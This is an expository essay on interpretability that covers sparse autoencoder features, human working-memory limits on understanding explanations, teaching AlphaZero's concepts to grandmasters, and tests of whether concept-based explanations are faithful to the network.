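One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.6 to identify the feature, each activation takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly would take 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits by the same formula. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding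 them.) The sparse autoencoder gives the shortest message, although the comparison slightly favours it because it rebuilds the activations only approximately.

The same reasoning can decide whether "sidewalktree" deserves to be a unit. Suppose that trees and sidewalks each appear in 10% of scenes, and that a unit is simply on or off. A unit that is on with probability $p$ costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

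bits per scene on average. The alternative to two separate units is to have three, for a tree alone, a sidewalk alone, and both together.

| Scenes with both | Two units: bits | Three units: bits | Two units: average active | Three units: average active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Counting active units favours "sidewalktree" in both cases. Description length favours it only when trees and sidewalks appear together often enough, which here means in more than about 2.5% of scenes, or a quarter of the scenes with a tree. By this standard, dividing a feature for the letter "P" into dozens of contexts, as one large dictionary did, is worthwhile only if the contexts are common and distinct enough to shorten the total description.

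The best unit therefore depends on the data. People who live on different streets could reasonably settle on different vocabularies. Peng and colleagues would reply that "tree" and "sidewalk" are still the atoms on every street where each sometimes appears without the other, and that a large enough dictionary would find them. Both positions can be right, because the parts of a representation needn't be the words that describe it most concisely.

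Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried their method on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the pictures equally well. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and very large ones learned something close to whole digits from the data. The shortest description used pen strokes that several digits share, which is probably also how a person would describe the digits.

A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand. In the earlier paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. This rules out codes that are short only because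 every symbol depends on the rest.

### Features in a hierarchy

Description length also gives a reason to keep a general unit alongside its special cases. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would use one unit for birds and another for other animals, which takes 0.938 bits per text. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" or "not a bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.922 bits. The average number of active units rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so a method that minimizes only the number of active units would never produce this hierarchy.

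In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder, most of them designed to encourage hierarchies, on three networks that process images. They treated one feature as the parent of another if the first was usually active when the second was, then checked whether the pairs made sense. For example, "tennis" should be broader than "tennis racket" and active in every picture where "tennis racket" is.

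Even the ordinary autoencoder sorted about a third of its features into sensible groups. But most designs produced hierarchies with only two levels. The exception was an autoencoder trained to rebuild each activation at several levels of sparsity at once. It grouped birds together, separated out chickens, and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also placed angels among the birds, and put swimming pools and billiard tables under a shared concept of "pool". Grandien and colleagues trace the pool grouping to CLIP, the network they studied, which learned from pictures paired with text and so places things with the same name close together.

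They also found a milder form of absorption, in which "tennis" and "tennis racket" are both active, but a stronger signal for the racket can come with a weaker one for tennis. The strength of "tennis" is then a misleading measure of how much tennis is in the picture, even though the feature fired correctly.

Imposing a hierarchy didn't solve the problem. One design built fixed groups of parent and child features into its architecture, which ensured that they fired together, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. These results show that features can fire in a hierarchy without their meanings forming one. They don't refute the prediction that parents return in large dictionaries, because the dictionaries tested were small, with roughly 6,000 features.

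### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some units may be indivisible and still need several directions, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models. A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle only with several separate directions, and nothing determines where on the circle they should go. Autoencoders trained with different seeds could therefore divide the same circle differently, which would explain some of the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues measured. On artificial data they built from low-dimensional groups of features, their autoencoders recovered the space each group occupied but not the individual features.

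Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use blocks of directions as the units instead. They write an activation as

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which version of the concept it is. An ordinary sparse autoencoder corresponds to $b = 1$. Any rotation of the directions within a block works equally well, so the unit is the space that they span together.

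Blocks save bits because one label covers several numbers. Identifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the 30 active directions individually among 3,000 takes about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on DINOv3, a network for images, and counted all the bits needed, including those for correcting errors. The descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. When they allowed each block 16 dimensions, the blocks effectively used about three on average.

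Fel and colleagues also returned to a well-known result about InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that respond to curves, each over a narrow range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders later filled the gaps with more features of the same kind. Fel and colleagues found a single block that stays active for curves at every orientation, with the orientation given by the position within the block. They could also explain why some of the curve neurons respond the same way when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, because those neurons pick up a part of the block's activity that repeats every half turn.

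Peng and colleagues answer that curved structures are consistent with one-dimensional atoms. They selected twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini dictionary and plotted the features' strengths for all 366 dates. The plot had the same curved arrangement as the embeddings. It did not use the features' directions, so the arrangement must come from which features are active together.

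This shows that twelve atoms can describe the calendar, but not that they describe it better than one block does. The twelve were chosen by exploring the dictionary with the months already in mind. Someone going through a list of 131,072 features one at a time would have no indication that these twelve belonged together, whereas a block would present the date as a single unit with a position on it.

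## How many concepts can a person follow, and can people learn new ones?

Psychologists have long studied how many things a person can keep in mind at once, and the limit varies with what the person already knows. Whether twelve features for the months are harder to follow than one block depends on this limit.

### What counts as one item

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller compared how much people could repeat back after hearing different kinds of list. They could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five words from a set of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit of information and a word from that set carries about ten, so people recalled about 50 bits with the words and nine with the digits. This kind of memory therefore isn't limited to a fixed amount of information. The number of items varied much less. Miller called these items chunks and described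 them as familiar units that take a great deal of learning to form.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates Miller's idea with the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who knows the American agencies has three items to remember (CIA, FBI and NSA), while someone who has never heard of them has nine. Miller's own example was a trainee telegraph operator, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, then words, and eventually phrases.

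Miller also describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith tried to teach people new chunks. Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits. In one scheme, each group of three became a digit from 0 to 7, so 101 000 100 became 5 0 4. People could remember about seven of these new digits, so the scheme should have let them recall about 21 binary digits instead of nine. They studied for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood. Every scheme helped, but by less than expected, and the shortfall was greater for larger groups. Miller thought people lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself on each scheme. He could remember 12 of the new digits and, as predicted, recalled about 36 binary digits with groups of three.

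A person can understand the definition of a new concept and still be unable to hold it in working memory as a single item. "Wheel" is a single item because nobody has to work out what it means. With a new concept, people have to remember the name and the definition and translate between them, until practice makes the translation almost automatic.

Later researchers lowered Miller's estimate of seven. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the limit is three to five chunks, and that Miller had meant his number partly as a rhetorical device. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who were prevented from silently rehearsing a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. The limit also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory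 Speed and Capacity* gives limits of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes.

Psychologists still disagree about why working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. In one, people have about four slots, and anything beyond that is lost. In the other, all the items share one resource, so each additional item makes the others less precise. Under either theory, a reader who tries to consider ten concepts together will do badly.

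These limits do not directly set a maximum length for an explanation, because the reader can look back at it. If the concepts' effects add up, the reader can take them one at a time. The limit matters more when concepts interact. For example, if sarcasm reverses the effect of negated praise, the reader has to consider both together. Four concepts that all affect each other have 16 combinations of present and absent. Zhang and Wang's requirement that few units be active is therefore most important for explanations that aren't plain sums.

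### Longer definitions are harder to learn

Some new concepts are harder to turn into chunks than others. Lage and colleagues cite Jacob Feldman's 2000 finding that concepts are harder to learn when they have higher Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest logical formula that defines them. Counting each use of a property, "red and square" has a length of two. "Red or square, but not both" has a length of four, because it means "red and not square, or square and not red". "Red car or red van" has a length of three, because it can be shortened to "red, and a car or a van".

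The length of a formula depends on the terms available, just as the number of interactions does. "Negated praise" has a short definition for someone who already has the concepts of negation and praise. For someone who lacks them, the definition is a list of 100 pairs of words. So a concept that is easy for one person to learn can be almost impossible for another, even though the network computes the same thing.

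### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked what the cognitive chunks of an explanation should be, and they then helped Lage and colleagues measure how much chunks burden a reader. The experiments used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. A rule might be that an alien who is laughing at the weekend should get fruit or spices. Half of the experiments used rules for recommending food in different settings, and the other half used rules for recommending drugs for different symptoms. The rules were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about cooking or medicine. A dictionary on the screen showed which foods or drugs belonged to each category.

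Participants answered three kinds of question:

- **Simulation.** Given the rules and a description of the alien, what would the system recommend?
- **Verification.** Does a suggested recommendation fit the rules?
- **Counterfactual.** If one fact about the alien changed, would that affect whether the recommendation was correct?

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in each of the two settings. They recruited 150 people online for each experiment, 900 in all, and analysed the results of 367 after excluding everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took over five minutes on a single question. They asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and timed only the correct answers. The table gives the average effect on answer time, with the smaller of the two settings' figures first.

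| Change to the rules | Effect on time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 and 1.2 seconds longer |
| One more term in the rules' outcomes | 1.6 and 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 0.9 and 1.9 seconds longer |
| One more chunk | 5.9 and 6.0 seconds longer |
| Chunks left unnamed | 7.9 and 13.0 seconds shorter |

Chunks and naming had statistically reliable effects in both settings, rules and outcome terms in only one, and repetition in neither. None of these changes reliably affected accuracy, probably because people took as long as they needed. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors, which matters because people often want an explanation to find out what would have changed the result.

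A new chunk took people as much time as five or six extra rules, but this comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of chunks. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues made every chunk necessary for the answer so that people couldn't skip any. A reader can skip most extra rules after a glance. If the later experiments followed the same design, part of the difference in time arose because people had to work through every chunk but could ignore most of the extra rules.

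### Does it help to name a combination?

In Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, a chunk was a combination of conditions, such as an alien "checking the news or coughing". In the named version, one line defined this combination as "windy", and other rules used that word. In the unnamed version, the rules spelled out the combination in full. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster without the names, although the researchers had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter. In one of the two settings, people also reliably rated the unnamed version as easier.

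Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. Smith's experiment suggests that unfamiliar names may also have been a problem. His participants had a few minutes to learn their new names, but Lage's had none, so they had to look up the definition whenever they saw "windy". The name may even have hindered them, because "windy" already means something else.

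Naming a combination of terms should reduce reading effort only if the name is used often enough. Suppose reading any term takes one unit of effort, and a chunk combines two terms. If the rules use the chunk $r$ times, the unnamed version takes $2r$ units. The named version takes three for the definition (the two terms and the name) and one for each use, or $3 + r$. The name adds effort for one or two uses, makes no difference at three, and saves effort after that. Once the reader knows the name by heart, the definition takes no effort and the name helps from the first use. This count omits the effort of looking back at the definition, and including it would raise the number of uses needed.

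So the experiment is good evidence that new names slow readers down, but little evidence about names they already know. Lage and colleagues recommend repeating it with more familiar concepts and with concepts that the rules use more often. Explaining a network with familiar words such as "wheel" and "stripes" avoids the problem. A label invented for "possessives and the word 'the'" would be new to readers, so someone who reads only a single explanation would probably do better with the description written out.

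### Thirty-two concepts or fewer?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested people on explanations that were weighted sums of familiar concepts. One explanation, for a picture of a bedroom, had 37 terms, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

The study recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten pictures, participants in these groups ticked the concepts they could see, and the computer used their ticks to update the scores of four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

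| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When people had more concepts to check, they missed more of those that were in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds when there were eight and 1.4 seconds when there were 32. People were hardly any better at identifying the network's prediction with concepts than with example pictures, and they took longer. This is a poor result, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had used only pictures for which the explanation was right, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%.

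Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts was about twice its standard error, while the differences in the last column were smaller than their standard errors. The fall is probably real, but the study can't show whether concepts are slightly better or slightly worse than examples.

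The last column is also narrower than its heading suggests, because for the groups with concepts it measures how well people spotted concepts in pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the scene that scored highest, given the concepts a person ticked, as that person's answer. A computer added up the scores, so nobody had to combine 32 concepts in their head. The study therefore doesn't test how many concepts people can reason with, and a task that did would probably be harder.

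Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, mainly because of participants' stated preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the network, then chose the trade-off they liked best. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%. The measurements don't change suddenly at 32. Recognition had already fallen by more than ten points at 16, and nobody did the recognition task with 64.

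They contrast this limit with existing methods, some of which use more than a thousand concepts. But a method with a large vocabulary can still use only a few concepts in each explanation, as De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck models do. A reader then has to check only those few.

### Whose limits?

Both studies recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and neither result applies easily to other readers. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their participants, so their figures come from people who were already comfortable with logical rules. They note that such models are meant for experts, whom these participants could only partly represent.

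Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers expect such knowledge to affect which explanations people prefer, but not how well they recognise concepts. A developer looking for a fault, for example, may accept a longer explanation if it is more accurate. Their view of recognition seems right for beds and sofas, but knowledge of the subject ought to matter a great deal for bird markings or signs of arthritis. A radiologist probably sees a bone spur as one thing, while a patient sees a patch of light grey and has to compare it with a description.

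An explanation with ten concepts can therefore be short for one reader and far too long for another. Anyone who reports how many concepts an explanation uses should also report who can recognise them immediately.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

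They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and represent it by a direction $v$ in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and compared it with poorer ones it had rejected. With $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected continuation, they looked for the vector with the smallest total of absolute entries such that

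$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

(The difference has to be above zero to be useful, since a vector of zeros would also meet this condition.) The concept is then something the preferred plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids.

Many of the resulting directions would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed.

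The second filter was novelty. Let $u_i^h$ be directions that span the activations for human games, and $u_i^a$ the same for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2,$$

which is positive when AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the concept than human games do. They kept a concept only if this held for every number of directions $k$ that they tried, which removed another 27%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

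The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

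| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to be consistent with the counts. Whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains and two losses, give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain still looks real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

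It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because Schut and colleagues had no comparison for them. They had also trained the student program on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players this strong already do so. Or the chosen positions may just be good general lessons, since training on a concept's positions made the student better even at random positions than training on random positions did.

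One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what the grandmasters were supposed to learn. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

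If the concept caused that improvement, the player learned to recognise, at least some of the time, something that nobody can yet describe. It would then be a concept for that player, even without a name. Its ingredients were mostly familiar, and the grandmasters' comments suggest that they were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them. The player was also a world champion, and a beginner would probably learn nothing from the same puzzles. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they held that people can learn only what is just beyond their present ability.

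### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples, but they could not easily discuss what they had learned. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts. Chess players already use words like "fork" and "pin" in place of longer descriptions. A good new word would apply often enough to be worth learning and be specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues also think new words protect against wishful thinking. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with the $M$ for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. However, people have to learn an unfamiliar label, whereas they can understand a familiar one immediately.

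Their method adds a word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers by which the model represents the word. The training examples consist of a prompt $x$ that contains the word, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller when the model favours the preferred response. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the word.

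Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a version of Google's model Gemma. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these requirements when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. A second new word was used to request variety. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, its guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

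Both words express human concepts to the model. Only the third trial went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the new word, "good$_M$", was trained to stand for the difference between the responses it scored highest and lowest. When asked for "extremely good$_M$" responses, Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5. For "extremely not good$_M$" the average was 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good$_M$, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest.

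These trials test whether a model, rather than a person, can learn a word. The researchers came closest to being human learners when they worked out part of the meaning of "good$_M$" by reading responses. They then described a "good$_M$" response in ordinary English as effusive, richly worded, and not a refusal.

### Do we need new words?

That outcome gives some support to an opposing view that Hewitt and colleagues discuss, that existing words are enough if people are willing to combine them. They reply that a long description is a poor substitute for a word. Without "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The evidence on chunks supports both sides. A familiar word saves effort every time people use it, but the alien experiments show that a new word can take more effort than the description it replaces. New words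 are therefore most promising for people who will use them constantly, such as engineers who work on one model for months. No reader could learn a word for each of the tens of thousands of features in a large dictionary.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, while others expect it to close. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a system that outperforms people must be doing something they don't yet know how to do, but it could also be doing familiar things faster or more reliably, as a calculator does. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, provide some evidence for a gap. They studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level, and its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contributed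 more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. Human concepts were therefore harder to detect in those layers. The network may have replaced them with its own concepts, but the result doesn't prove that it did.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete and exact map of a network's parts, which some researchers would prefer to new vocabulary, would let people understand the network. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand it in any meaningful way. They add that nobody chooses the parts in such a map with a human learner in mind, so there is no reason to expect that people can learn them.

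Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They would judge a word by whether people can do something useful with it, such as ask for answers that are good$_M$ but short. A word could pass this test without naming anything the model uses when the word is absent, because training optimizes the embedding only to produce the preferred responses.

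## Does an explanation in concepts describe what the network does?

Whether an explanation in concepts is faithful depends on three separate claims: that the activations contain the concepts, that the network uses them, and that together they account for the network's whole output. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

An invented network shows how they differ. It labels a picture "bedroom" when the picture contains a bed and either a lamp or a curtain, or both. Each of the three objects appears in half the pictures, independently of the other two.

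### Three claims and their tests

Researchers test whether activations contain a concept by training a classifier on them, as they do to find concept directions. Suppose a classifier detects carpets from the bedroom network's activations with 95% accuracy. The activations contain information about carpets, but the network's rule doesn't involve carpets, so removing every carpet would leave its answers unchanged.

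Failing to find a concept can be more informative than finding one. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) train a classifier to detect a concept from a layer's output. The classifier has the same structure as the rest of the network after that layer, and its training starts from the network's own weights. They argue that if this classifier can't learn to detect the concept, the rest of the network can't be using it. This is reasonable, but training can also fail because there are too few examples.

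Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention. The simplest way to erase a concept is to subtract the part of the activation $a$ that lies along the concept's direction $v$, which has length 1:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v.$$

For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2.6, and erasing the concept leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a strength of zero. Researchers then run the rest of the network on the new activation. If erasing "bed" changes the label, the label depended on something along that direction. Steering instead adds a multiple of $v$ to see whether more of the concept changes the output.

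The third claim needs a completeness score, which *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives its main term. Applied to the network's own predictions $\hat{y}(x)$, it is

$$\sup_g \Pr\Big[\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k h_k\big(g(c(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $c(x)$ is the list of concept scores, $g$ tries to rebuild the activation from those scores, and $h$ is the rest of the network. The score is the share of predictions that the best possible $g$ can recover from the concepts alone.

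When the prediction and the concept are each either yes or no, this is how often the best guess from the concept matches the network. Half of the pictures contain a bed, and the network labels three quarters of those, and none of the others, "bedroom". Guessing "bedroom" whenever there is a bed is right in 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 87.5% of pictures. Always guessing "not a bedroom" would already be right in 62.5%, so the explanation, which leaves out two of the three concepts, is less complete than 87.5% suggests.

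A list of concepts can be complete even if the network doesn't use them. The work on bottlenecks showed that scores for random words can preserve a whole activation, so a list of words like "teapot" and "Tuesday" could get a perfect completeness score.

### When one concept matters only with another

Interactions between raw variables were a reason to use concepts, but concepts interact too. With $B$, $L$ and $C$ equal to 1 when there is a bed, a lamp or a curtain and 0 otherwise, the bedroom network computes

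$$BL + BC - BLC.$$

No concept has any effect alone. In a picture with all three objects, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the bed and 1/6 each for the lamp and the curtain. They add up to the correct total, but they don't show that a lamp has no effect without a bed, or that a curtain can replace the lamp.

The 2019 paper on completeness also proposed ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts. The three concepts together raise the main term from 62.5% to 100%. The bed receives about 29 of those 37.5 points, and the lamp and curtain receive about 4 each. Knowing whether there is a lamp adds nothing until one also knows about the bed and the curtain.

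A weighted sum of concepts can predict perfectly and still mislead. If the bed counts for 2 points, the lamp and curtain for 1 each, and "bedroom" requires at least 3, the sum gives the right label for every picture. But it also implies that a lamp makes a room without a bed a little more like a bedroom, which is false for this network.

Some rules can't be expressed by any weighted sum. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili give the example of a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B, or C and D, but not a mixed pair such as A and C. If the symptoms have weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the diagnosis requires a total of at least $t$, then $a + b$ and $c + d$ must each be at least $t$, so the four weights add up to at least $2t$. But $a + c$ and $b + d$ must each be less than $t$, so the same weights add up to less than $2t$, which is a contradiction.

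Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili propose a decision tree over concepts instead. For the bedroom network, the tree would test for a bed first, then for a lamp, and for a curtain only if there is no lamp.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient sets

Another way to show interactions is to list the smallest sets of concepts that are enough for the prediction. In a picture with all three objects, these are {bed, lamp} and {bed, curtain}. Each set is minimal because neither of its concepts is enough alone. A second list gives the smallest sets whose removal changes the label, which are {bed} and {lamp, curtain}. Every set in one list shares at least one concept with every set in the other, which helps algorithms search for both lists at once.

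Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for such sets in real image networks. They get a direction for each concept from CLIP's representation of sentences about it, so they need no labelled pictures. To test a set, they translate the network's activation into CLIP's space, erase every concept outside the set, translate the result back and check whether the prediction stays the same.

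With 300 concepts there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations to erase, which is too many to test. The shortcut is to assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. A set of concepts is then sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the other concepts are erased, which takes a single run to check.

They tested five networks on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images, and grouped the pictures by the network's behaviour, such as cars that it labelled correctly. They found up to thousands of different sets of concepts, but for most behaviours ten or fewer sets covered every picture. Sets of one or two concepts covered more pictures than larger sets. For example, "harbour" alone was enough for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer.

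This is encouraging, because readers can't follow thousands of explanations. However, small sets would probably recur more often anyway, because 300 concepts form 44,850 pairs but about 4.5 million triples, so a given triple is less likely to appear twice. The number of sets found also depended heavily on the search algorithm. For correctly labelled cars, one algorithm found an average of 8 sets per picture whose removal changed the label, while another found about 1,600 using the same erasure method.

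Some of the most widely applicable sets made no sense. "Fairy" and "coal" were each sufficient for many satellite pictures of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a network relies on irrelevant concepts, but the direction CLIP provides for "fairy" may instead represent something else in satellite pictures. Their erasure method also leaves in place any part of the activation outside the span of the listed concepts, so a set may be sufficient only in combination with something those concepts don't capture.

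Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, prove that their sets are sufficient, without assuming that restored concepts are harmless. They treat each neuron in the second-to-last layer as a concept, and require that its activation lie between 0 and 1 and that the last layer be linear. Let $x_q$ be the activation of neuron $q$, let $\Delta_q$ be how much more its weight favours the predicted class than a rival class, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two classes' constant terms. If only the neurons in $S$ keep their values, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

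$$\Gamma(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q).$$

The set is sufficient if this is above zero for every rival. Suppose three neurons have $\Delta$ equal to 4, 2 and −1, the first has an activation of 0.9, and $\delta$ is 0. Keeping only the first gives 3.6 + 0 − 1 = 2.6, so that neuron guarantees the prediction against this rival, whatever the activations of the other two.

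In a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the best of their search methods still needed an average of 354 of the 512 neurons. Nobody could follow an explanation of that size, and the neurons have no names. The sets are so large because the guarantee covers every value the other neurons could take, including combinations that no picture would produce. Hoarau and colleagues also observe that several neurons often encode the same concept, so the sets contain more neurons than concepts.

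### Learned features against simpler methods

The features of a sparse autoencoder are useful for faithful explanations only if they track concepts and affect the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these features with simpler methods on both counts. For each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for learned features. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

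The simplest alternative, difference in means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it and uses the result as a direction. Another alternative was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

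| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Learned feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
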